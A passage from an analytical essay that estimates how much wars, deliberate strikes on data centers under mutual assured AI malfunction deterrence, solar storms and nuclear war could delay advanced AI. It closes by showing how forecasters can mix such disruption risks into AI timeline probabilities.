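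A war could also lead governments to spend much more on military AI. In *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a small Manifold market, traders bet on whether this would outweigh the damage to chip supplies, as measured by the change in Metaculus's forecast for human-level AI. In December 2025, they gave an 18% chance that a war would bring the forecast date forward.

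## How much delay would the destruction of data centers cause?

The wars and disasters described so far would harm AI as a side effect. Some strategists expect governments to attack AI infrastructure deliberately, to stop a rival from building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, predicted this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of Scale AI. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy.

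*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that governments would hold back from racing to superintelligence, or negotiate, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage it if it raced ahead. On this argument, a country that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that no rival could resist, and might even be able to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Other governments couldn't rely on a promise that it would never do so, and would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could carry out the threat because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large data centers, and because powerful states could block the chip supply for months or years.

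How well this works depends partly on how long the damage would last. A government might accept a delay of a few months, but it could lose the lead if the delay lasted several years.

### A model of strikes on national compute

A strike model published online with its code estimates the delay for the United States and China. It starts with a target, such as the effective compute needed to train a superintelligent AI, and projects when each country would reach it. The growth of world compute comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and the national shares come mostly from Epoch AI's data. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the date of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will have cut off some of China's imports, smuggling and foreign rentals. Software improves as in the AI Futures Model described earlier.

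The model then removes compute from the projection and calculates how much later the country reaches the target. Its author varied four things:

- the share of national compute destroyed
- whether chip production stopped too
- whether the destruction happened once or continued
- whether the government then gave the surviving compute to one developer.

Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's present compute in a single attack would have very little effect on the date of advanced AI. Each year's new chips add more compute than the previous year's did, so even a 90% loss would soon be small compared with the country's total compute.

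The longest delay from stopping chip production was nearly ten times as long as when only existing chips were lost. In this scenario, the leading chipmakers in Taiwan and China shut down, which the author expects would remove more than 90% of new compute for years. The effect was large only if production stopped early, because developers close to superintelligence would already have most of the chips they needed.

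Losing chips and production together didn't make the longest delay much longer, but the delay shrank more slowly as superintelligence approached. The most extreme scenario, which added the continuing destruction of 90% of all new compute, caused by far the longest delays.

In every scenario, an attack in the year before superintelligence would have arrived delayed it by at most three years. For attacks in general, the author suggests a delay of roughly one to five years.

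### Why production matters more than existing chips

The earlier chip-stock equations, with the same 2.5-fold annual growth, reproduce most of this pattern without assuming any software progress. The table shows how long the attack delays the stock from reaching a given level, depending on when it would otherwise have reached it.

| Loss | Level due in 3 months | Level due in 1 year | Level due in 2 years |
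|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of chips | 7 months late | 4 months late | 2 months late |
| 90% of production | 1.1 years late | 2.0 years late | 2.3 years late |
| 90% of both | 2.5 years late | 2.5 years late | 2.5 years late |
| 90% of both, then 90% of every new delivery | 5 years late | 5 years late | 5 years late |

A country that loses 90% of its chips and 90% of its production will have, at every later date, a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had. Compute takes 2.5 years to grow tenfold, so the country stays 2.5 years behind. Compared with losing production alone, losing the chips as well more than doubles the delay in reaching a compute level that was due in three months, but adds only about two months for a level due in two years. In the strike model, too, destroying chips adds the most delay when the milestone is near.

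In the last row, factories produce only a tenth of the planned chips, and only a tenth of those survive in use, so new compute arrives at 1% of the planned rate.

These are delays in compute. The strike model's three-year limit is shorter than the five years in the last row, probably in large part because software keeps improving on the remaining chips.

A threat to chip production is strongest early, when governments have the least evidence that superintelligence is coming. If production stopped three years before a milestone, 94% of the chips that developers would have had by the milestone would not yet exist. If it stopped one year before, the figure would be 60%.

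### Giving the surviving chips to one developer

A government under attack might take over the country's remaining compute and give it to its leading AI developer. In the strike model, that developer receives 90% of the surviving chips and 90% of all later ones, and uses them only for AI research and training. This nearly cancels the delay from losing both chips and production.

Such a large effect is possible because the leading developer normally has only a small part of its country's compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, which was about 15% of the compute running in the United States if all of them were there. The strike model assumes that a leading developer uses 37% of its compute to serve customers and 63% for research. A developer with 15% of its country's compute would therefore use about 9.5% of the country's compute for research.

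| Chips destroyed | Units left in the country | Developer's research compute after the takeover | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (only production stops) | 100 | 90 | 9.5 times as much |
| 50% | 50 | 45 | 4.8 times as much |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 5% less |

In the last case, the developer has almost as much research compute as before. If chip production has also fallen by 90%, the developer's 90% share of new chips leaves it about 5% below its old growth path, a delay of less than three weeks.

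In the milder cases, an attack could speed up the leading developer. The strike model's author gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that alarms the American government into pooling the country's compute. The leading American developer might then have more compute than it would have had without the blockade.

The delay depends heavily on how much compute the leading developer would have had without the attack. If its share of national compute had already grown to 40%, with the same 63% going to research, losing 90% of chips and production would set it back 13 months, even after the takeover. If the government had pooled all the compute before the attack, a takeover afterward would add none, and the delay would be the full 2.5 years.

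That last case could well arise, because the author expects fear of a rival's AI to push governments towards both strikes and nationalization. A government that seriously feared an attack might therefore already have pooled its compute. The offset comes from concentrating compute, which a government could do without being attacked, so it doesn't show that the destroyed chips were of little value.

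The takeover would also be harder than in the model, where the transfer happens in the month of the attack. The government would have to seize chips from several owners, cancel their customers' contracts and adapt software to different kinds of hardware in scattered data centers. Companies that depend on AI services would lose them during a national emergency, and the armed forces would want some of the compute too. The offset would therefore be smaller and slower than in the model.

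### Would rebuilding continue at full speed?

In the strike model, the country builds new data centers on its original schedule after the attack. The author acknowledges that this describes a government determined to race ahead regardless of the consequences. In reality, investors and insurers might refuse to back buildings that an enemy had just shown it could destroy.

The claim that losing existing chips matters little holds only if construction continues without even a short pause. Suppose a country loses 90% of its chips while factories elsewhere are undamaged. If its whole expansion program also slips by a year, its chip stock reaches five times its original level about 14 months late, rather than 2 without the slip.

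Delay is also expensive for the companies building data centers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled data center finances and found that the time needed to get a site running affects profits more than energy costs or tax incentives do. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, which is between a tenth and a fifth of the initial investment at the construction costs given earlier ($24 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt). This estimate covers ordinary peacetime delays. After an attack, investors would also have to consider the risk of a second one.

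A government could pay for rebuilding, and would have a strong reason to if it believed that national survival depended on AI. It could also shorten permit procedures and move data centers to the front of the queue for electricity. But it would still have to wait for factories to build large transformers. The Gulf data centers hit in 2026 show that a damaged site can stay out of service for many months while the threat of further strikes remains.

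The model removes chips and leaves everything else in place, including power stations and the engineers who run the clusters. The country would recover more slowly if an attack also damaged the electricity supply or if experienced staff left for safer jobs. So the assumptions about construction, money, power and staff all make the estimated delay too short. They matter most in scenarios where only existing chips are lost, because a country that can't get new chips has little use for new buildings.

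These estimates may overstate the delay because they assume that production falls by 90%. If undamaged chipmakers replaced enough of the lost output to limit the fall to 80%, the delay in reaching five times today's stock would drop from 2.3 years to 1.6. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that they could do this quickly, but it is more plausible over several years.

Slower growth before the attack would lengthen the delay. A country that loses 90% of its chips and production falls 3.3 years behind if compute doubles every year, compared with 2.5 years at the recent rate.

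### Would software progress make up for the lost chips?

The strike model assumes that AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. Its conclusion that governments can't hold back superintelligence indefinitely depends on such an intelligence explosion being under way.

The delay therefore depends on how far research labor can replace experiments, which is unsettled. If it largely can, a country with a tenth of its expected compute could still advance quickly, and the delay might be well under three years. In METR's simpler model, however, losing 90% of compute cuts research output by about 80% at middle settings, even before counting the AI researchers who would have run on the lost chips. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, which leave out AI researchers, the delay in AI eventually becomes as long as the delay in compute. If research depends more on experiments than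 it does in the AI Futures Model, the strike model's assumption about software makes its delays too short.

The delay also depends on how far AI has progressed when the attack happens. If AI automates coding as early as the AI Futures Project's 2026 update suggests, a larger share of the chips developers use to reach that milestone will be ones that exist today. Stopping production would then cause less delay than under a later forecast, and destroying existing chips would cause somewhat more.

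These points make a delay of one to five years a reasonable estimate for a country that loses both its chips and its supply of new ones. I am less confident in the small delays estimated for losing chips alone, since a year's pause in construction would make them several times longer. The estimate for the final year before superintelligence is the least certain because it depends on an acceleration that no one has yet observed in full.

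### Would the threat deter anyone?

The best-known objection to MAIM is that it lacks what made nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a government can recognize a nuclear attack, see it coming and usually tell who launched it. It can also be confident that enough of its own weapons will survive to devastate the attacker. Sabotage of an AI project offers no such certainty, because the victim can rebuild its data centers or move the training elsewhere.

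Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the comparison with MAD only as an illustration. MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, so the attacker's identity matters. Under MAIM, a government acts before its rival has superintelligence. The rival has reason to fear losing its project even if it would never learn who was responsible. This answers the objection about attribution but not the one about rebuilding.

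A second dispute is over when a government would act. AI abilities grow gradually, so a country could keep advancing in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, objects that this is the last possible moment to respond. Progress might by then be too fast for a rival to notice and act in time. Even developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can improve after training ends.

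Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years. They also argue that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

A government needs to know roughly what its rival is doing, or it could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is about this difficulty. Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government would need the information from inspections before it could make a convincing threat.

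MIRI proposes instead to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Both are easier to observe than the abilities of an unreleased model. The strike model gives this idea some support, since lost production causes the most delay when it happens early. However, governments would have to restrict chips that people also use for harmless purposes, at a time when many governments would doubt the danger.

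### Is a delay enough of a threat?

MIRI also doubts that a delay would frighten a government that believed its survival was at stake. If the government expects superintelligence to bring world dominance, getting it two years late may seem better than giving up. RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make the related point that a country loses its project whether it stops to avoid sabotage or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope.

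In every scenario of the strike model, a government willing to pay for rebuilding can eventually reach superintelligence, which mostly supports the critics on this point. A MIRI essay reports a similar pattern in war games about AI. The American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them in the games its author had seen. War games reflect their designers' and players' expectations, so they are weak evidence about what real governments could do.

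Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A country that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on protection, which leaves less for research. It may also avoid the kinds of research most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignores milder measures and refuses to negotiate, other governments learn something about its intentions.

This claim is more modest than deterrence in the nuclear sense, and the evidence fits it better. It also means that the effect of a delay depends on the size of the leader's lead. A one-year delay would matter a great deal to a country only six months ahead, because its rival could overtake it, but much less to a country three years ahead. The threat is therefore strongest between countries at similar stages of AI development, which are also the least likely to fear being left far behind.

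The attacker would also face serious risks. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A military strike on American soil would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might prefer the uncertain threat of American superintelligence to the more familiar threat of nuclear war. According to the strike model, causing a delay of several years would take a very large attack, so the attacker could hardly present it as a limited warning. An attack on the chip supply would also hurt China's own AI companies, which still depend on foreign chips.

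Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race to superintelligence would bring these dangers with or without MAIM. They want governments to agree in advance on what would provoke sabotage and to begin with mild measures, to leave time to calm a crisis. These rules and warnings would help if governments were going to attack anyway, but encouraging governments to prepare for sabotage could create a conflict if they would otherwise have tolerated a rival's AI.

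### How likely are such attacks?

Governments have less reason to attack data centers if superintelligence can't defeat nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider it an open question whether it could. Nuclear weapons are fairly simple machines and don't share a network that an enemy could break into. Some are on submarines, which are hard to find because sea water limits how far a useful signal can travel. Countries would also strengthen their nuclear forces if AI seemed about to threaten them. If nuclear deterrence survived, a country that lost the AI race would lose influence abroad but could still defend its territory.

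That conclusion weakens the case for a strike but doesn't eliminate it. A government could decide to strike without being certain that its nuclear forces would fail, and some governments might fight to keep their influence abroad. Goldstein and Salib also warn that steps countries might take to protect their nuclear forces, such as letting more people order a launch, would raise the risk of accidental war.

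Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument by dividing it into three claims. There is a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, there is a 60% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens too, there is a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying the three gives:

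0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

The 25% is better read as the chance that sabotage delays AI by at least six months and the United States then gives way. Delaney describes it as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, but the second claim already includes a six-month delay, so the first two claims alone give a 42% chance of that delay.

Both figures are one person's judgment. Judging by the strike model, the second claim may overestimate what sabotage can do. A single attack on existing chips might not delay AI by six months if rebuilding went well. To cause that much delay, China would probably need to disrupt the chip supply or keep up the sabotage for a long time. A reader who replied to Delaney's essay gave about 60% for the whole chain with milder sabotage and 17% with the most extreme, but warned that the separate probabilities are closely linked. The gap is wide because it is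 much easier to imagine governments interfering with each other's computers than bombing each other's cities.

### Would the extra time be useful?

An attack on one country's data centers could delay AI less worldwide than in that country. Suppose the United States would reach superintelligence first, with China seven months behind, which is the average gap between their models since 2023. If an attack set the United States back three years and left China untouched, the world would have superintelligence only seven months late. The delay might be longer, because Chinese developers would no longer have American models to learn from. To delay superintelligence worldwide by several years, both countries would have to lose compute, or the attacker would have to stop its own project as well.

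Delaney thinks China might agree to a joint slowdown, because a government worried enough about superintelligence to attack a rival would probably also accept limits on its own AI if the rival did the same. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM can hold off superintelligence for some years, until governments can replace threats with agreements that both sides can check.

Governments could use the extra time to avoid being dominated by a rival, and researchers could use it to work on alignment, the problem of making advanced AI pursue the goals people intend. The strike model's author argues that time gained by force would serve both purposes poorly. An attack would convince the victim that its fears were justified. The victim would probably move its AI work into protected facilities under military control and prioritize systems that could defend it. If the victim won the race anyway, it would have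 less reason to treat the attacker generously.

Secrecy would especially harm alignment research, which benefits from outside scrutiny and shared results. A compute shortage would make this worse, because alignment researchers need chips for experiments and would have to compete for them with people trying to restore the country's lead. But the delay could allow more time for work that needs few chips, and a frightening crisis might persuade leaders to take the dangers of AI more seriously.

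Whether the delay is worth the risk depends on judgments that models of chip supplies can't settle. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China doesn't resist. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a serious risk of conflict to get one, but someone who expects alignment to go well, or who fears nuclear war more, would not.

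With reliable verification, two governments could slow AI development without destroying anything. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centers and technology that confirms where chips are, and Delaney recommends more research on such methods whether or not one favors MAIM. These checks would be much harder to introduce after an attack, since a country that had just lost its data centers would be reluctant to let the attacker inspect the new ones.

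## Would a nuclear war or a severe solar storm stop AI development?

The delays estimated so far are for cases where most of the industrial economy keeps working. A country that loses data centers can still order transformers from a factory that has electricity, and a chipmaker that loses one source of helium can buy from another. A nuclear war or an extreme solar storm could damage power, transport and manufacturing at the same time, including the companies that make replacement parts.

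### When one repair has to wait for another

If engineers can repair several damaged systems independently, recovery takes as long as the slowest repair. If each repair needs something that the one before it provides, the times add up. The chain from the power grid to a new AI data center might look like this, with illustrative times:

| Stage | What it waits for | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Replacement transformers | 12 months |
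| Chemicals, gases and silicon wafers | Reliable electricity | 6 months |
| Chip factories | Materials, machines and electricity | 24 months |
| Data centers | New chips | 3 months |

The repairs would take 24 months if they could all be done at the same time and 45 months if they had to be done in sequence. Some work could overlap, since builders can put up a fab before the chemical plants are back at full output. But the times in the table assume that suppliers are working normally. A transformer factory without reliable electricity or steel could not deliver in 12 months, and every stage would take longer if experienced engineers had died or fled.

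Some dependencies are circular. NASA's *Severe Space Weather*, an article about a 2008 workshop on solar storms, gives the example of water and electricity. A long blackout cuts off the water supply, and without water on site a power station can't restart its generator. Recovery then requires water or electricity from outside, so it depends heavily on how much of the surrounding region, or the world, is undamaged.

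### How a solar storm damages a power grid

The Sun sometimes throws off a huge cloud of magnetized gas, called a coronal mass ejection. It reaches Earth in 14 to 96 hours, according to the *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The cloud drives currents of millions of amperes through the upper atmosphere, which disturb Earth's magnetic field. The changing field produces an electric field in the ground, which pushes a slowly varying current through long conductors such as transmission lines. The current enters and leaves the lines through the transformers' ground connections.

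For example, take an electric field of 5 volts per kilometer along a 200 km line with a total resistance of 5 ohms:

voltage = 5 × 200 = 1,000 volts

current = 1,000 / 5 = 200 amps

A transmission line has three sets of conductors, called phases, so each phase carries about 67 amps of this extra current.

Transformers need current that reverses many times a second. An added steady current magnetizes the iron core so strongly in one direction that, for half of each cycle, the core can't hold any more magnetism. The excess leaks into other metal parts and heats them, sometimes enough to melt the copper windings. The transformer also draws more reactive power, which the grid needs to keep its voltage up, and distorted currents can trigger safety devices that disconnect the equipment supplying it. If the voltage falls too far, the grid collapses.

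A solar storm in March 1989 caused both kinds of failure, grid collapse and transformer damage. Quebec's grid went from normal operation to complete collapse in 92 seconds (Kappenman 2010, *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid*), and more than six million people lost power for nine hours. The storm also ruined a large transformer at a nuclear power station in New Jersey. NERC expects operators to restore a collapsed grid within hours or days, but replacing a transformer takes months unless there is a spare nearby.

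### How long would the blackout last?

The most alarming estimates come from Kappenman's model, the basis for figures presented at a 2008 workshop. In the workshop's scenario, more than 350 transformers are at risk of permanent damage and 130 million Americans lose power. Kappenman's 2010 report examines a storm ten times as intense as the 1989 one and concludes that the losses would exceed the world's annual production of such transformers. *New Scientist*, quoted in the blog post *Space Storm Insurance*, attributed an estimated recovery time of four to ten years to the National Academies. But *Severe Space Weather Events* (2008), the National Research Council's report on the workshop, records the views of individual participants, not a finding of the Academies.

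The estimated damage in this model depends on how much current a transformer is assumed to survive. Kappenman used a threshold of 90 amps per phase for the workshop and also tried 30, which at least doubled the estimated damage. The 67 amps in the example above would destroy a transformer only at the 30-amp threshold. Some real transformers have failed at less than 30 amps and others have survived more, because their designs differ.

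NERC rejects the prediction of mass transformer failures and considers voltage collapse far more likely, although some older designs could be damaged. The power industry led the task force behind this conclusion and would have to pay for extra protection, so it had a reason to prefer the milder view. However, the 1989 storm mostly fits NERC's account, while a 2003 storm fits Kappenman's better because it damaged at least 12 large transformers in South Africa, a region that engineers had thought too far from the magnetic poles to be at risk. In *Addressing Space Weather Impacts on the US Electric Grid*, a presentation for the American energy regulator FERC, Waggel concluded that there was too little information to say which kind of failure was more likely.

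Lloyd's estimated in *Solar Storm Risk to the North American Electric Grid* (2013) that a storm like the one in 1859, the most extreme on record, would leave 20 to 40 million people without power for anywhere from 16 days to one or two years, depending mostly on the availability of spare transformers. A study by the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a severe solar storm could knock out parts of the American grid for up to a year, according to Power Magazine's *Severe Solar Storm Could Shut Down U.S. Grid for Months, Study Says*.

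A newer estimate is much lower. In *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024) calculated the currents in more than 16,000 American transmission lines and the chance that each substation would fail. In a once-in-250-years storm, 5.7 million people would lose power, at a cost of $2.04 billion a day. Oughton and colleagues call this a lower bound because it covers only overheated transformers, not voltage collapse. But they also assume that every place experiences its worst conditions at once, which raises the figure. When they compared the model with currents measured in Tennessee during a storm in May 2024, the match ranged from fairly good to almost none.

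The low figure is compatible with NERC's view. A storm could black out a large area for a day or two and leave a much smaller area without power for months. In Kappenman's scenario, a large area stays without power for a long time. That would require many transformers to fail together, which no storm has yet caused.

### How likely is a storm like the one in 1859?

Published estimates of the chance of such a storm within ten years range from about 1% to 12%. The highest is Riley's. *Solar extreme events* (2015) suggests that 12% is too high because the largest events seem to be rarer than the pattern of smaller ones implies, and it cites an independent estimate of 3% from essentially the same information. *Short term Variability of the Sun Earth System* (2015) cites Kataoka's estimate of 4% to 6% and an estimate by Yermolaev and colleagues of one such storm every 500 years. *The Sun and Space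 Weather* (2022) classes the 1859 storm as a once-in-1,000-years event, while Lloyd's estimates once in 150 years from old records of auroras.

An average interval of N years converts to a probability as follows:

chance within ten years = 1 − e^(−10/N)

| Estimate | Average interval | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Riley | About 80 years | 12% |
| Lloyd's | 150 years (range 100–250) | 6% (4–10%) |
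| Kataoka | About 160–250 years | 4–6% |
| Yermolaev and colleagues | 500 years | 2% |
| *The Sun and Space Weather* | 1,000 years | 1% |

The estimates differ partly because nobody knows exactly how strong the 1859 storm was. The 1989 storm reached −589 nanotesla on the usual scale, while reconstructions of the 1859 storm range from −850 to −1,760. Whether an eruption causes a storm also depends largely on chance. *Extreme solar events* (2022) describes an eruption that would have caused a storm of about −1,400 if its magnetic field had pointed south when it arrived.

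### What a solar storm would do to AI

Almost all AI chips would survive a severe solar storm, because it would induce dangerous currents only in conductors many kilometers long, and the wiring inside a chip or a data center is far too short. However, the chips might have no electricity.

No published study appears to estimate the effect on AI timelines, but the blackout estimates allow a rough calculation. Suppose American data centers lose power in the same proportion as the country's 340 million people. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute. If a share f of world capacity is off and capacity normally grows 2.5-fold a year, the working capacity is behind its trend by:

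years behind = −ln(1 − f) / ln(2.5)

| Blackout estimate | People without power | World AI capacity off | Time behind trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oughton and colleagues | 5.7 million | 1% | 5 days |
| Lloyd's | 20–40 million | 4–8% | 2 to 5 weeks |
| Kappenman | 130 million | 28% | 4 months |

These figures apply while the power is off, and most of the lost capacity returns when power is restored. They could be too low if data centers are concentrated in the areas at greatest risk, which include the northern Midwest and the Northeast. Sites that have their own generators and still receive fuel could lose less capacity than the figures suggest.

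A severe storm might delay AI more by holding up construction. New data centers need transformers too, and buyers already waited more than two years for large ones in 2025. If repairs used up a year of the world's transformer production, much of the planned expansion would have to wait, and AI compute could fall up to a year behind. Developers could avoid part of that delay by building in countries with undamaged grids or using equipment they had already received.

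Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea would probably be safer in a solar storm than data centers in the northern United States, because they are much farther from the magnetic poles. A study that Oughton and colleagues cite put Japan's losses from severe space weather at only $130 million to $160 million a day. But South Africa's transformer failures show that distance from the poles does not give complete protection.

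Grid operators can also prepare. Satellites give hours to days of warning that a cloud is coming, though the direction of its magnetic field becomes clear only 15 to 30 minutes before it arrives. Lloyd's estimated that devices to block the induced currents in the 1,000 most vulnerable transformers would cost about $100 million, less than 1% of the cost of one gigawatt of AI capacity.

### Electromagnetic pulse

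A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere sends out an electromagnetic pulse over a very large area. EPRI (2017), the American power industry's research institute, explains that the slow part of the pulse lasts for minutes and affects transformers much as a solar storm does. An American government commission warned in 2008 that such a pulse could disable parts of the grid for months to a year or more, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Warns of Perils Related to Electric Grid Transformer Failure* (2010).

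The nuclear pulse also has a very fast part that can damage electronics directly, which a solar storm can't do. Some AI chips, power supplies and network switches might fail even in buildings far from any blast. It is hard to predict how many, because walls, metal cabinets and cables affect how much of the pulse reaches the equipment. Repairs would be slower than after a solar storm if the grid, its electronic controls and the data centers all needed new parts.

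### Three kinds of nuclear war

No published study appears to estimate how a nuclear war would change AI timelines. Researchers have studied the famine that might follow and how countries recovered from earlier wars, but applying those results to AI relies on informal argument and rough arithmetic. The effect would depend mainly on which countries the war destroyed.

A regional war, for example between India and Pakistan, would leave nearly all AI chips and chip factories undamaged. The greatest danger to AI would be a famine caused by smoke. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after such a war, mostly because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, simulated the fires from a smaller war and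 found that too little soot would rise high enough to cool the climate for long. If they are right, the delay to AI would come mainly from disrupted trade and investment and might last only months. A worldwide famine could delay AI much longer, because Taiwan and South Korea import most of their grain. They could outbid poorer countries, but exporters might stop selling.

A war between the United States and Russia could spare East Asia's chip factories but destroy most of the world's data centers. Suppose all American AI compute were lost, leaving 28% of the world's stock. If chip production also fell to 28% of its trend, because the largest buyers were gone, and then grew at its old rate, AI compute would stay about 1.4 years behind its earlier trend. This is very optimistic, because the war would damage the chip industry even if the factories survived. American companies design most AI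 chips and make many of the machines used in the factories, and American investors have paid for much of the growth. If the stock grew only 1.4-fold a year after the war, it would take almost four years to return to its pre-war size.

A war that also destroyed the chip industries of East Asia and Europe would stop the supply of new chips for much longer. About 18% of AI compute is outside the United States and China, though part of it is in countries that such a war might hit. If all of it survived and a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about 6% of today's stock would be left after ten years. That is roughly what the world had in late 2023, and enough to train a model like GPT-4. A shortage of working chips might limit AI development less than a lack of spare electricity and of people free to work on it while food and medicine were scarce.

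The Second World War shows that countries can recover from enormous destruction within a generation. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) found that the typical bombed Japanese city regained its former size relative to other cities within about 15 years. But Japan could import machines and technology from an undamaged United States, and it was rebuilding a much simpler economy. After a war that destroyed the whole chip industry, the survivors would have to restore thousands of specialized suppliers in many countries, and much of the knowledge would have died with the engineers. A delay of decades is plausible, but that is a guess rather than a study's finding.

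### Would governments hurry AI after a war?

One informal argument is that only the destruction of chip factories, data centers, power supplies and experts would hold AI back for long. After a smaller war, governments would spend more on AI as a source of new weapons or protection. A government that had just been through a nuclear war would especially want AI that might disable an enemy's nuclear arsenal.

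The opposing argument, also informal, is that a war between great powers would slow AI well before anyone bombed a chip factory. Trade between the United States and China would end, and each could disable the other's power grid with electromagnetic pulses or cyberattacks. Neither government could then do much to speed up AI, even if it urgently wanted to.

The Second World War partly supports each side. The United States built an atomic bomb in about three years, but its factories and power stations were out of reach of enemy bombers. Germany also began a nuclear weapons program but never came close to a bomb. Urgency is therefore most likely to speed up AI in countries whose industry survives. After a war between the United States and Russia, one such country could be China, which has about 10% of the world's AI compute and its own chip factories.

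The timing of the war would also matter. The online essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that rapid AI progress would make nuclear war more likely. If so, war is most likely when developers already have most of the chips they need. A government that still had those chips, the latest models and enough electricity after the war might finish developing advanced AI without waiting for the chip industry to recover.

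## How should an AI forecast allow for these disruptions?

The delays estimated so far apply only if a disruption happens, so a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive has to weigh them against the chance that none happens. Many published AI timelines skip this step, either leaving out wars and disasters or assuming that none will interrupt progress.

### What current forecasts assume

In a survey, AI Impacts (2022) asked AI researchers how many years it would take for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It told them to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so their forecasts don't account for the chance of one.

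*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) acknowledges that the AI Futures Project had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns. The project's supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed that they did not. The group now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing the likelihood of various slowdowns.

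In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They mean an AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Taken literally, the condition excludes a government-ordered pause but not a blockade of Taiwan. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and adds that it would arrive later if companies or governments acted together to limit progress.

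Metaculus simply asks when someone will announce a general AI system, so its forecasters should include the risk of war in their estimates. In November 2025, the page for its question on "weakly general" AI listed a Chinese war over Taiwan as a key factor. The median forecast was then November 2027, which doesn't show how much delay the forecasters had allowed for.

The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that a model can leave such shocks out, but asks forecasters to say so when they do this and to estimate the risk if it is significant. The AI Futures Project has now disclosed this omission, which lets other people add the risk themselves.

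### Mixing the timelines

A forecaster can add disruptions to an existing timeline in four steps:

1. Start with a forecast for undisturbed progress.
2. List the disruptions that could cause a significant delay.
3. Give each one a yearly probability and a range of possible delays.
4. Shift the original forecast by each delay, and average the results according to their probabilities.

As a formula:

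P(AI by year t) = p₀ × P(T ≤ t) + p₁ × P(T + D₁ ≤ t) + p₂ × P(T + D₂ ≤ t) + …

T is the arrival date without a disruption, p₀ is the chance that no disruption comes first, and p₁ is the chance of a disruption that causes the delay D₁. The AI Futures Project uses similar arithmetic to combine three methods of predicting when AI will automate coding. Its weights reflect how much each forecaster trusts a method, whereas p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of events.

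Suppose an undisturbed forecast gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2028, 20% in 2029, 40% in 2030, 20% in 2031 and 10% in 2032. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a disruption that costs three years. The mean arrival date moves by:

0.2 × 3 = 0.6 years

The rest of the forecast doesn't move by the same amount:

| Chance that AI arrives by the end of | Without the risk | With the risk |
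|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 8% |
| 2029 | 30% | 24% |
| 2030 | 70% | 56% |
| 2031 | 90% | 74% |
| 2032 | 100% | 86% |
| 2033 | 100% | 94% |
| 2035 | 100% | 100% |

If AI is equally likely to arrive at any point within a given year, the median moves by only about four months, from the middle of 2030 to late October 2030. The date by which AI has a 90% chance of arriving moves by a year and a half, from the end of 2031 to the middle of 2033. A forecaster who publishes only the median therefore hides most of a disruption's effect.

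The range of delays matters as well as the average. If half the disruptions delay AI by one year and the other half by five, the mean arrival date is still 0.6 years later, but the chance that AI arrives after 2034 rises from 2% to 7%.

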